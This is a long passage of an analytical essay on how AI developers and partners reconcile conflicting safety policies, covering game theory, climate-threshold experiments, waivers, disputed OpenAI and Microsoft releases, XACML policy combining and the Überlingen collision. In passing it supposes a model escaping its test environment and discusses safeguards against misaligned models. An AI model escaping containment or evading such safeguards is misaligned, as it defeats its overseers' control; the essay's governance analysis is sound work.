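Now suppose a developer that is lax while the other is strict captures most of the market, so its result rises from 3 to 5. A then averages 2 + 3*p* by being lax, which is more than 4*p* for any probability *p*. Even if A is certain that B will be strict, it gets 5 by being lax and only 4 by being strict. B reasons the same way, so both are lax and get 2, when they could have had 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the version with 3 an assurance game.

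Verification can be enough to solve the assurance game. If a trusted inspector confirms that B's safeguards are in place before A has to choose, A does best to be strict too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the inspector's report wouldn't change A's choice, because A would profit from being lax while B is strict.

A penalty does change the prisoner's dilemma. If every lax developer pays a fine worth more than 1, a developer with a strict rival does better to be strict. With a fine of 1.5, though, being strict is better only if the rival is more than 50% likely to be strict. With a fine above 2, being strict is better whatever the rival does. In the assurance game, a fine of 0.5 lowers the required probability that the rival will be strict from two-thirds to a half.

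Penalties also require verification, because a lax developer has to be caught before it can be fined. If inspectors catch only half of the offenders, the fine has to be twice as large to have the same deterrent effect. Gallagher doubts that California's maximum of $1 million per violation deters anyone, given that Anthropic's annual revenue rate was reportedly nearing $20 billion when she wrote.

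Real developers also meet more than once. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that turns lax alone gains 1 in that round, but loses 2 in every later round if its rival then turns lax for good. The threat of those losses is enough to keep it strict if it values each round at more than a third of the one before and its rival would notice the change.

It is hard to tell whether AI developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI argues that common standards would protect careful companies, but a company would say this in an assurance game, and also in a prisoner's dilemma if it hoped its rivals would become strict. A company's willingness to accept a penalty for its own laxity is a better sign of which game it is in.

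### Experiments with uncertain thresholds

In both games, the developers know what each outcome is worth, but real developers don't know how much caution is enough to prevent a disaster. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that this uncertainty alone can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) had 500 students in Magdeburg play a game for real money in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1 for a common pot. Every chip in the pot paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the pot fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying chips, the students announced a target for the group and a pledge of their own, neither of them binding. They could buy chips only once.

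The threshold averaged 150 chips in all five versions of the game. Some groups knew the exact number, while others knew only the range from which a computer would draw it. Ten groups played each version.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average chips per group | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 153.5 | 80% |
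| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 112.9 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 | 18% |

In the second version, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. As the range widened, the average contribution fell from 15.1 chips to 7.7, but the average pledge rose slightly, from 14.7 to 15.8, so no one could have detected the drop from the pledges alone.

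The sudden drop after the second version follows from the price of a chip. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, for a net cost of €0.95, but it also makes the €15 loss less likely. If the range is 10 chips wide, each chip lowers the probability of the loss by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, the reduction is 5 points, worth €0.75. The buyer expects to lose money once the range is wider than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips, although a chip in the 20-wide range still saves the whole group €7.50 in expected losses.

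Mengesha cites this experiment and attributes the collapse to the players' doubts about one another. But in Barrett and Dannenberg's model, a wide range makes holding back profitable even for a player who fully trusts the other nine. Mengesha also writes that doubt about the consequences of crossing a threshold has the same effect, but Barrett and Dannenberg had found in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) that cooperation survived doubt about the size of the loss and collapsed only under doubt about the threshold's location.

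A warning that narrows the range may help if it is precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six had ten rounds to contribute enough money to reach a threshold, which was either exactly $120 or uncertain with an average of $120. Nine of ten groups raised $120 when they knew the threshold, but only three of ten did when they knew only that it was between $0 and $240. When a warning halfway through narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, seven of ten raised $120. With so few groups, the difference between three and seven could be chance, though the warned groups contributed significantly more in the second half. A less precise warning, of $84 to $156, made little difference.

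The general lesson probably applies to AI. If nobody can say how capable a model must be before it is dangerous, a developer can't tell whether one more precaution will matter, and is tempted to leave it to others. The exact dividing line doesn't carry over, because the students knew the range, the odds and the loss, and AI developers know none of these. It is also unclear how much worse this lack of knowledge makes things. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies find that groups do worse when they don't know the odds, while others find no significant effect.

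A strict AI developer can't make up for a rival that publishes the weights of a dangerous model, whereas a generous student in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment could make up for a stingy one, because only the total in the pot counted. However, a few large companies that release models several times a year can react to one another, while the students had only one chance.

Better measurement would therefore have to greatly reduce the uncertainty about where the danger begins. Perplexity, the measure OpenAI proposes, may not do so. InfoCom reports that Pachocki concedes it misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Where uncertainty remains high, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement, citing the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A fine for crossing an agreed capability threshold without safeguards could work similarly,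 because developers would know the threshold even if they didn't know where the danger begins.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional commitment is a safety promise whose force depends on what other developers do. It protects a company from being strict alone. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has such a clause, which applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a model raises the risk for everyone, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve.

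OpenAI may then lower its safeguards for that type of capability, but only if it can "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Those who responded included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The criticism centred on the statement "we may adjust our requirements" in OpenAI's announcement. The next sentence lists the conditions for an adjustment, so the clause is narrower than the quotation suggests.

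OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions, and the condition about overall risk becomes weak if several companies use it. Once one careless model is on the market, each additional one adds only a little risk. Each company could truthfully say that its own change made no meaningful difference, while the total risk kept growing.

In theory, a conditional commitment could also make rivals more careful. If B knows that A will copy any laxity, B can't expect to be lax alone, so it has to choose between a payoff of 4, if both are strict, and 2, if both are lax. This works in the prisoner's dilemma too, as long as A reacts quickly. OpenAI's clause is a weak threat of this kind, because OpenAI promises to stay stricter than its rival and not to raise the overall risk. Those limits are good for the public, which would suffer from any retaliation, but they leave the lax rival with most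 of its advantage.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI would rewrite its framework, and the clause may change as a result. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify the company's new model as Critical.

Google DeepMind's framework states that its measures work only if other developers match them. In the game, this is why a developer that is strict alone gets 0. The claim is truer of some measures than others. Guarding a model's weights does little for society if thieves can steal an equally capable model elsewhere. But stopping one's own models from breaking into other companies prevents harm whatever rivals do, so a rival's lax policy is a poor reason to drop that safeguard.

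Anthropic originally promised to pause if a model reached a threshold and the required safeguards weren't ready, regardless of what anyone else did. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its policy dropped that commitment. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

Gallagher quotes two explanations from people at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". The people who run the tests have a strong reason not to find a capability if that finding would force a ruinous pause. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

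Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers behind expensive training runs would not tolerate lost returns. She concludes that Anthropic's policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. Kaplan gives a similar reason but uses it to justify Anthropic promising less, while Gallagher wants binding standards that the companies don't write themselves.

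Karnofsky's argument is harder for the critics to answer, because binding standards could put the same pressure on a company's testers. That pressure would be a reason to have someone else run the tests, but it doesn't show that crossing a threshold should have no consequences. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic should now be more willing to report that a model has crossed a threshold, and outsiders can watch for that.

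### When different rules are useful experiments

Differences between policies can also be useful. When nobody knows the best rule, companies that try different ones may learn more than companies that all adopt the same mistaken one. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, makes a related point about California's law. As Gallagher summarises him, AI changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards, so leaving the details open may be a strength of the law.

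Companies do copy from one another. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. This counts against Gallagher's prediction that companies' own policies will converge on the weakest rules, although Anthropic's change in February supports it. Good ideas seem to spread most easily when they require little of a company, and a new type of report requires far less than a pause.

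An experiment also needs a result that people can see. Two companies could try different fraud filters, count the cases that got through, and both adopt the better filter within months. Companies can't compare policies against rare disasters this way. A policy that leads to one disaster every fifty years on average would have about a 90% chance of going five years without one. The company with the lax policy would then look as safe as the others and would have spent less.

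The case for different rules is strongest when failures are frequent, small and reversible, and when the companies publish results that others can compare. It is weakest when one failure could harm millions of people who never agreed to the experiment. It also doesn't justify a difference that exists only because one company wanted to save money, since nobody is trying to learn from the difference.

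Even useful differences can cause trouble between partners. Mengesha recommends procedures that are compatible but not uniform, which is easier than reaching full agreement. For example, two companies could keep different safeguards but measure uplift from the same baseline and tell each other when a model reaches either company's trigger.

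## Telling an override from non-compliance

While two policies differ, someone will eventually act against one of them. That person usually claims to have had permission or says the rule didn't cover the case, while the other party calls the action a breach. Five questions can show who is right, and they work best in a fixed order because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

### Five questions and six outcomes

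The first question is whether the rule bound the person or company that acted. A developer's safety framework binds its own staff, but it binds a partner only if the partner agreed to follow it. The model and the activity must also fall within the rule's scope, and the model must have reached the trigger. Otherwise nobody broke the rule, even if the act was reckless.

If the rule did apply, the next question is whether anyone was entitled to set it aside. The rule or a contract may give someone this power, but seniority alone doesn't. A distributor's chief executive can order employees to start a trial, but can't release the distributor from a promise it made to the developer.

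For the act to count as an override, that person must also have followed the procedure beforehand. A board that approves a trial after it has begun may forgive the distributor, but nobody with authority weighed the risk while there was still time to avoid it. If late approval counted as an override, companies would have a reason to act before asking, since a board finds it harder to stop a running product than to refuse a request.

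The next check is whether anyone recorded the reasons, scope and duration, because without a record, an exception for one trial can turn into standing practice. The last check is whether anyone told the people who relied on the rule, because a partner may have skipped its own tests, believing the developer had done them. If the procedure requires a record and notice, an exception without them is invalid. If it doesn't, an unwritten override can still be valid, but the party that claims it should have to prove it.

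In the search-engine example, the distributor starts its trial before the safety board finishes its review. That early start could be any of six things, depending on the answers.

| Outcome | What happened before the trial |
| --- | --- |
| Override | The board, which may suspend its own rule, ordered an early start to replace a faulty product |
| Waiver | The distributor asked for an exception, and the board allowed 2,000 users for two weeks |
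| Amendment | The board changed the rule, so that trials on fewer than 5,000 users no longer need a review |
| Reinterpretation | The board kept the wording but decided that "the public" had never included so small a trial |
| A rule that never applied | The distributor had never agreed to follow the rule |
| Non-compliance | The distributor had agreed to follow the rule and started without an exception |

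People often confuse amendment with reinterpretation. An amendment changes the rule from a certain date, so earlier breaches remain breaches. A reinterpretation also covers the past, because if the rule never meant what critics thought, the conduct they objected to never broke it. A reinterpretation also needs no new text, so a company under pressure may be tempted to call a change a clarification. A company's reading deserves more trust if the company stated it before needing it and keeps to it when it becomes inconvenient. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it rewrote its published policy, so the change was an amendment.

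### How NASA grants a waiver

NASA's waiver procedure answers all five questions. NASA projects have to follow requirements from several offices, and a project manager who finds a requirement too slow or expensive can't simply drop it.

Suppose a safety office requires 100 hours of testing for a valve and a project wants to launch after 80. According to NASA's *Waiver Process*, the project sends a waiver request to the lead technical authority at the level where it needs the waiver. A technical authority is a specialist, such as an engineer or safety expert, who judges the request separately from the project's management. The office that set the requirement remains responsible for it unless that responsibility has been delegated.

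NASA's *Waiver FAQs* states that if several organisations agreed to a requirement, all of them must agree to waive it, unless they have formally delegated the decision. It also requires that the next level of management and technical authority be told about the request in good time.

NASA also limits who may decide. Its *Technical Authority Process* states that an individual "cannot grade his or her own work". An engineer who also helps to run a project can't decide on such a waiver unless another engineer without that double role agrees. The manager in the valve example can therefore argue for 80 hours but can't grant them.

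These explanations date from about 2008, and NASA has since revised its project rules, but newer documents contain the same main elements. At the Armstrong Flight Research Center, NASA (2021) requires a form for waiving any local rule that affects several organisations, and both the project and its technical authority must approve the waiver. For software, the technical authority signs the list of requirements itself, and the project records the reasons for any change. Pellicciotti, the agency's chief engineer, asked for a prompt copy of every approved exception to the requirements his office owns.

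An organisation can't use its own procedure to waive someone else's rule. NASA states that the Ames Research Center's waiver procedure does not replace the procedure for waiving requirements set by an authority outside the centre. By the same logic, a distributor can't use its internal exception process to escape a developer's rule that it has agreed to follow.

A specialist who thinks a waiver would be a mistake can file a formal dissent. NASA called this a "dissenting opinion" until NASA (2020) renamed it. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, the two sides first try to resolve the issue themselves. If they fail, their attempt still produces a clear statement of the disagreement, which helps the next manager decide faster. The process is meant to give decision-makers all the relevant facts and concerns in time.

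Two separate companies could copy the form, the independent signature and the record. They could also write a joint statement of their disagreement, but they would have no common manager to send it to. NASA's procedure can only show that someone with authority accepted 80 hours of testing, not that 80 hours is enough.

### Who can make an exception at an AI developer

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff test a model, then write one report on the results and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reads both and can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept "any residual risks". The board may later reverse that decision.

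If the chief executive rejects the group's advice, he isn't overriding a rule, because the advice isn't binding. OpenAI's binding rule is that a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. The framework gives no one a general power to waive this rule. Its only explicit exception of this kind applies when rivals release dangerous models without comparable safeguards.

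But the chief executive hardly needs a waiver if he can decide that the safeguards are sufficient. Suppose the advisory group finds that they aren't, and he agrees but wants to release the model anyway. His power to accept residual risk might cover this, or it might cover only the risk that remains once the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could make this clearer by adding a waiver clause that says who can release a model despite an adverse finding, and for how long.

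NASA requires a signature from someone outside the project, whereas OpenAI's leadership appoints the group that advises it. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the framework didn't name the group's members. When OpenAI later broke up its preparedness team, its president, Greg Brockman, described the change as "deeper integration" of research, safety and model development, according to CTech. Reviewers who work closely with developers may understand a model better, but they are more likely to be reviewing their own work.

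The board's Safety and Security Committee is more independent. Altman used to sit on it, but he left when OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee's remit covers all of OpenAI, including the for-profit company. But the framework doesn't require the committee's approval before a release.

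OpenAI does better on records. It promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI must also write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. Those conditions work much like an expiry date on a waiver. OpenAI has 30 days after a material update to this framework to publish the change and its reasons, so a partner could rely on an outdated text for a month.

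An outsider can tell whose approval Anthropic's risk reports need because the company's policy names those people. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't name anyone, so an outsider can't check whether the right people approved an exception.

Google DeepMind's framework also gives the company discretion by allowing exceptions for small private releases and for security levels. If the company uses either exception for a reason the framework allows, it is complying and needs no waiver. Such clauses make a policy easier to follow, but they also make it harder to prove that a company has broken it.

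### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard it can be to tell a reinterpretation from non-compliance. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required. The law separately prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

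According to Fortune, OpenAI disputed this reading of its framework and pointed to the safety report published with the model, which said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company was treating the launch as High and "activating the associated safeguards". Otherwise, OpenAI might have argued that the rule never applied, because it had no definitive evidence that the model was High. The only remaining question is which safeguards the rating required.

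Two other passages in the framework weaken OpenAI's reading. One concerns long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyber attack, without human direction. The framework calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. It doesn't require the model to have shown such autonomy. But the report is listed in a column headed "Potential response", which gives OpenAI some room to argue that it is optional.

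The other passage lists ways to show that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm, such as testing to show that it can't act autonomously. OpenAI can therefore satisfy the requirement by proving that the model lacks autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, the requirement doesn't exist until someone establishes that the model is autonomous. This difference matters because OpenAI had no robust test for autonomy, and it advertised the model as suited to "long-running tasks".

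The critics' case also has a gap. The disputed requirement applies to "large-scale internal deployment", so releasing the model to the public wouldn't by itself break it. The critics would have to show that OpenAI used the model widely inside the company without adequate safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), the safeguards OpenAI listed at launch were safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced capabilities and enforcement against misuse. Most of these are aimed at malicious users, but the framework also allows some of them to be used as evidence of protection against a misaligned model.

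OpenAI's framework lets the advisory group decide whether a model is covered, but it doesn't specify who settles a dispute about which safeguards apply. Even if OpenAI's leadership had that power, the company published its interpretation along with the model, too late for anyone relying on the older text to object. The release was therefore a reinterpretation at best. If OpenAI used the model widely in-house without adequate safeguards against misalignment, non-compliance is the better description.

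No public ruling on the allegation is known. A similar complaint might be harder to bring today. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which now serves as its framework under the California law. It has a cyber tier with almost the same trigger as High, but it doesn't contain the disputed sentence about internal deployment. That sentence remains in the older framework, which OpenAI still uses for its own decisions.

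### Did OpenAI have to halt work on Astra?

OpenAI's framework has a stricter rule for Critical models. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, eleven days after warning that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI reported that some training and evaluation of the model met its new security requirements, while many other tasks remained paused.

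Continuing some of this work may look like a breach, but the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the new safeguards, so it needed no override if it specified them before continuing. OpenAI could also argue that the halt hadn't begun, because it didn't confirm the Critical rating until 1 September. That argument is weaker, since OpenAI has written in its other framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

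Some critics thought the halt should have started earlier. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and the founder of the Midas Project, who both believed that OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face attack already appeared to be Critical. Their dispute with OpenAI is a factual one about whether a model had reached the trigger. A dated record of when OpenAI reached each finding, specified each safeguard and resumed each task would settle much of it.

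### Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI was applying its own rules in these disputes, but the GPT-4 test in India involved a rule it shared with Microsoft. Microsoft told the British government that the two companies had set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They had defined capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or "downstream deployment", which includes use in a partner's product. Reviewers also looked for abilities nobody had yet noticed. Microsoft said the companies had used this process for several models, including GPT-4.

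Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a different account in their April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, which is discussed in an interview by Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026). According to Madhyamam's summary, they drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. They reported that Microsoft went ahead with the 2022 test without the joint board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice.

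Both accounts could be true. The board may have reviewed GPT-4 before its general release in 2023 but not before the Indian trial. Microsoft's statement to the British government doesn't distinguish the trial from the general release.

Earlier reporting supports parts of the story. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot months before it became notorious for a strange conversation with a New York Times columnist. Microsoft told Semafor at the time that it had begun testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India in late 2020. The test began before the joint board's processes existed, so starting it couldn't have broken the board's rules. But Microsoft's statement doesn't rule out a later switch to GPT-4 in the same trial. Microsoft reportedly first denied using GPT-4 there, then confirmed it.

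| Question | Answer for the test in India |
| --- | --- |
| Did the rule bind Microsoft? | Probably, by Microsoft's own description of the joint reviews, but the agreement isn't public and may have exempted small trials |
| Could anyone set it aside? | Perhaps the joint board, but its powers aren't public |
| Did they do so before the test? | Reportedly not |
| Did they record the reasons, scope and duration? | No public record is known |
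| Did they tell those who relied on the rule? | Reportedly not the users |

If the agreement covered small trials, the reports describe non-compliance. Microsoft's best defence would be that the agreement didn't cover them, and its text could settle that question. OpenAI's reported advice against the test couldn't, because a company can ignore advice without breaking a rule. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* reports a warning about the pace of the Bing launch, which wouldn't settle the question for the same reason.

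Microsoft had a reason to test on real users. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Axios in 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab", according to *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. That reason could have supported a request for a waiver, but it wasn't itself permission to test.

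OpenAI's conduct is also disputed. Windows Central reported that Altman knew about the test and didn't share the information, but also that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations. The test was one of the warning signs that led the board to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. If Altman did privately approve the test, his approval would count as an override only if the agreement let him act without the joint board.

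### Disputed approvals for other versions of GPT-4

Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a charity to a business went to trial in 2026. Tasha McCauley, a former board member, testified that Altman had told the board that three variants of ChatGPT had passed through the deployment safety board. She said only one had done so at the time, according to Courthouse News.

Musk's lawyer made a different allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. He claimed that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reported that an expert witness on nonprofit governance, assuming the lawyer's account was true, said a board couldn't accept such conduct.

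These allegations call for different evidence. If an executive says a product passed its review, the board can ask for the signed approval. If he says it needed no review, the board has to look at the scope of the rule and any legal advice he relied on. A director who asks only whether a product is "cleared" may not learn which claim the executive is making.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Her testimony makes a misunderstanding about approvals more plausible but doesn't prove there was one. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't show which products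 had passed a review.

### Can there be an override without a superior?

One might argue that equals can never override each other's rules, because an override requires a superior. Suppose Microsoft promises OpenAI that it will wait for a review. If OpenAI releases Microsoft from the promise, that is consent. If OpenAI refuses and Microsoft goes ahead anyway, that is a breach.

The argument is right about two companies that have delegated no decisions. NASA applies the same principle by requiring consent from every organisation that agreed to a requirement before anyone can waive it. But NASA makes an exception for decisions that those organisations have formally delegated, and companies can delegate decisions too.

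Suppose a developer and a distributor sign a contract that creates a board of five. Each company appoints two members, and together they choose a neutral fifth. The contract lets a majority suspend the review rule for a limited trial. The distributor asks for a trial on 2,000 users, the developer's members vote against it, and the board approves it three to two. The developer didn't consent to this trial, but the distributor broke no rule, because the board overrode the developer's objection.

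By signing the contract, the developer consented to a way of making decisions, and it can't withdraw that consent each time it loses a vote. The board's power is still weaker than a manager's power over two teams, because either company can eventually leave the contract. So although equals can't override each other, they can create a body that can override either of them while the contract lasts.

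This depends on how the board votes. If every exception needs a unanimous vote, each company has a veto, and a waiver is just the companies' consent. If each company appoints half the members and nobody can break a tie, the board can grant an exception only when at least one member votes against their own company's position.

Microsoft has publicly described the Deployment Safety Board's reviews and thresholds, but not a voting rule or any power to grant exceptions. So the board may have been able to override either company, or it may have needed both to agree. Either way, based on the reported facts, the test in India wasn't an override, because the board hadn't cleared it and OpenAI had advised against it.

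Even a valid waiver would have settled the matter only between the two companies. They could release each other from a promise, but they couldn't consent to the risk on behalf of the Bing users in India, who reportedly didn't know they were testing a new model.

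## Working under two sets of rules before the conflict is settled

Two companies may need weeks to agree on an exception or set up a joint board, and their staff need to know what to do in the meantime. Staff can follow the stricter rule, the rule of the company that runs the system, or the rule of the company that would bear the harm. They can also stop the shared work until the companies settle the conflict.

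### What speaks for each choice

It is usually best to start with the stricter rule because mistakes made under it are easier to undo. If the extra caution proves unnecessary, the companies have lost some time and money, whereas a developer can't take back published model weights. Suppose a two-week delay costs $200,000 and a break-in would cost $50 million. The delay is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 0.4 percentage points. The companies may agree that the reduction is larger than that even if they disagree about its exact size.

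If both parties follow the stricter rule until the conflict is settled, the stricter party gets its way from the first day and has little reason to settle quickly. A deadline helps only if missing it hurts both parties. If the laxer rule took effect on the deadline, the laxer party would have a reason to stall. If the shared work stopped on that date, both would have a reason to settle, provided that both want the work to continue.

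If staff follow the rules of the company that runs the system, they have one set of instructions, from the company that can see what is happening and act on it. A test team that had to check two manuals before each step would work slowly and make mistakes. But the company running the system may know little about the model on its servers. A cloud provider, for example, might have detailed rules for keeping intruders out but none for a model that tries to escape.

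The two parties can follow the rules of whichever one would bear the harm, since it has the strongest reason to get them right. A hospital that lets a software company test a model on patient records, for example, can reasonably insist on its own privacy rules until the two agree on others. This doesn't work when the harm would fall on outsiders, such as the Bing users in India, because nobody in the negotiation represents them.

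Stopping the work makes sense if nobody can tell which rule is safer, but stopping can do harm too. If two companies jointly monitor a model the public already uses, stopping leaves the public less protected. A company that loses little from a delay can also threaten to stop in order to get its way.

### Four ways to combine two policies

Computer security has a more exact way to describe these choices. The industry consortium OASIS publishes XACML, a standard for software that decides who may open a file or use a service. Several policies may cover the same request and give different answers, so the standard includes methods for combining the answers.

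One rule has the software refuse a request if any policy forbids it, and another has it grant the request if any policy allows it. Under "first applicable", the software checks the policies in a fixed order and follows the first one that covers the request. Under "only one applicable", it returns an error if more than one policy covers the request.

Suppose a developer asks an outside evaluator to test an unreleased model. The developer's policy allows tests without the usual filters against misuse, forbids connecting the test machines to the internet, and doesn't mention record-keeping. The evaluator's policy forbids running any model without filters, allows internet connections for realistic exercises, and lets staff keep test records for 90 days. In the table, the developer's policy comes first in the order.

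| Request | Developer | Evaluator | Any denial wins | Any permission wins | First applicable | Only one applicable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the model without filters | Allows | Forbids | No | Yes | Yes | Error |
| Connect the test to the internet | Forbids | Allows | No | Yes | No | Error |
| Keep records for 90 days | No rule | Allows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Following the stricter rule means, more precisely, that an action is forbidden if either policy forbids it ("any denial wins"). Here that keeps the test off the internet, but it also stops the evaluator from running the model without filters, which may be the only way to find out what the model can do. The stricter rule can therefore block a test that would have made everyone safer.

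"Any permission wins" allows all three requests, including the internet connection that the developer had forbidden. Under this method, a company's prohibition doesn't protect it if its partner has a laxer rule.

The result of the "first applicable" method depends on the order of the policies. If the evaluator's policy came first, the answers to the first two requests would be reversed. Two companies that want to give priority to the policy of whoever runs the system can therefore put that policy first and use the other to fill the gaps. Giving priority to the policy of whoever bears the harm is more complicated, because the order would have to change with the kind of harm.

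Under "only one applicable", the first two requests get no answer, so that part of the work stops until someone decides. The stoppage is inconvenient, but it reveals every overlap the companies haven't discussed.

The companies can also use different methods for different requests. A request to start a risky activity should usually be refused if either company denies it, but a request to end one should be granted if either company permits it, so that either can halt a test without the other's consent. If one denial were enough to block a request to end a test, a company whose policy forbade interruptions could keep a dangerous test running.

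No method of combining two policies settles a request that neither policy covers. XACML software reports that no policy applies, and whoever sets it up must decide in advance whether to grant or refuse such requests. Companies that combine safety policies also need a default, because new models can do things that nobody anticipated when writing the policies.

### When each rule commands what the other forbids

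XACML mainly permits or denies requests. Safety policies also require people to act, and in those cases refusing every request may break the rules.

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model has left its test environment. The developer's rule requires staff to leave the test machines untouched for investigators, but the evaluator's rule requires them to wipe the machines within an hour. Each rule forbids what the other requires, so "any denial wins" rules out both courses of action. Stopping work doesn't help either, because after an hour the staff will have followed the developer's rule and broken the evaluator's.

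Neither rule is stricter, because each protects against a different danger. With more time, the companies might find a compromise, such as disconnecting the machines, copying their contents and then wiping them. With an hour or less, the staff need a precedence rule, which is an advance agreement on which of two conflicting rules to follow.

### The collision over Überlingen

The aviation industry learned this from a collision near Überlingen, Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were both flying at about 36,000 feet. Both had TCAS, an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and issues spoken orders to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate their orders, so when one aircraft is ordered to climb, the other is ordered to descend.

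The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
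| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller misses the report |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board die |

The Tupolev's crew had just begun to descend when they received the TCAS order to climb. The copilot pointed out the order, and the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The discussion ended when the controller told them again to descend. He didn't know about the TCAS orders, and the Boeing's crew was also descending, following TCAS.

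The danger came from one crew following the controller while the other followed TCAS. Either the controller or TCAS alone could have kept the aircraft apart. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't reacted.

The manuals didn't settle whether air traffic control or TCAS had priority. The Tupolev operator's manual called air traffic control the "main and major condition" of avoiding collisions. It also prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS order, yet listed the response to such an order as a recommendation. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which pilots could take to mean that the controller had priority, but it also instructed them to follow TCAS except in an emergency. The Boeing's crew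 had trained in a programme based on an American circular that the BFU considered clear.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) hadn't resolved the question either. Its operating procedures left pilots free to use their own judgement and didn't cover TCAS orders that contradicted a controller's instructions. ICAO had published a clear note about pilots acting against TCAS, but in a volume made up mostly of technical specifications. Under another ICAO text, controllers were not to interfere once a pilot had reported a TCAS order. This didn't help at Überlingen, because the controller never took in the report.

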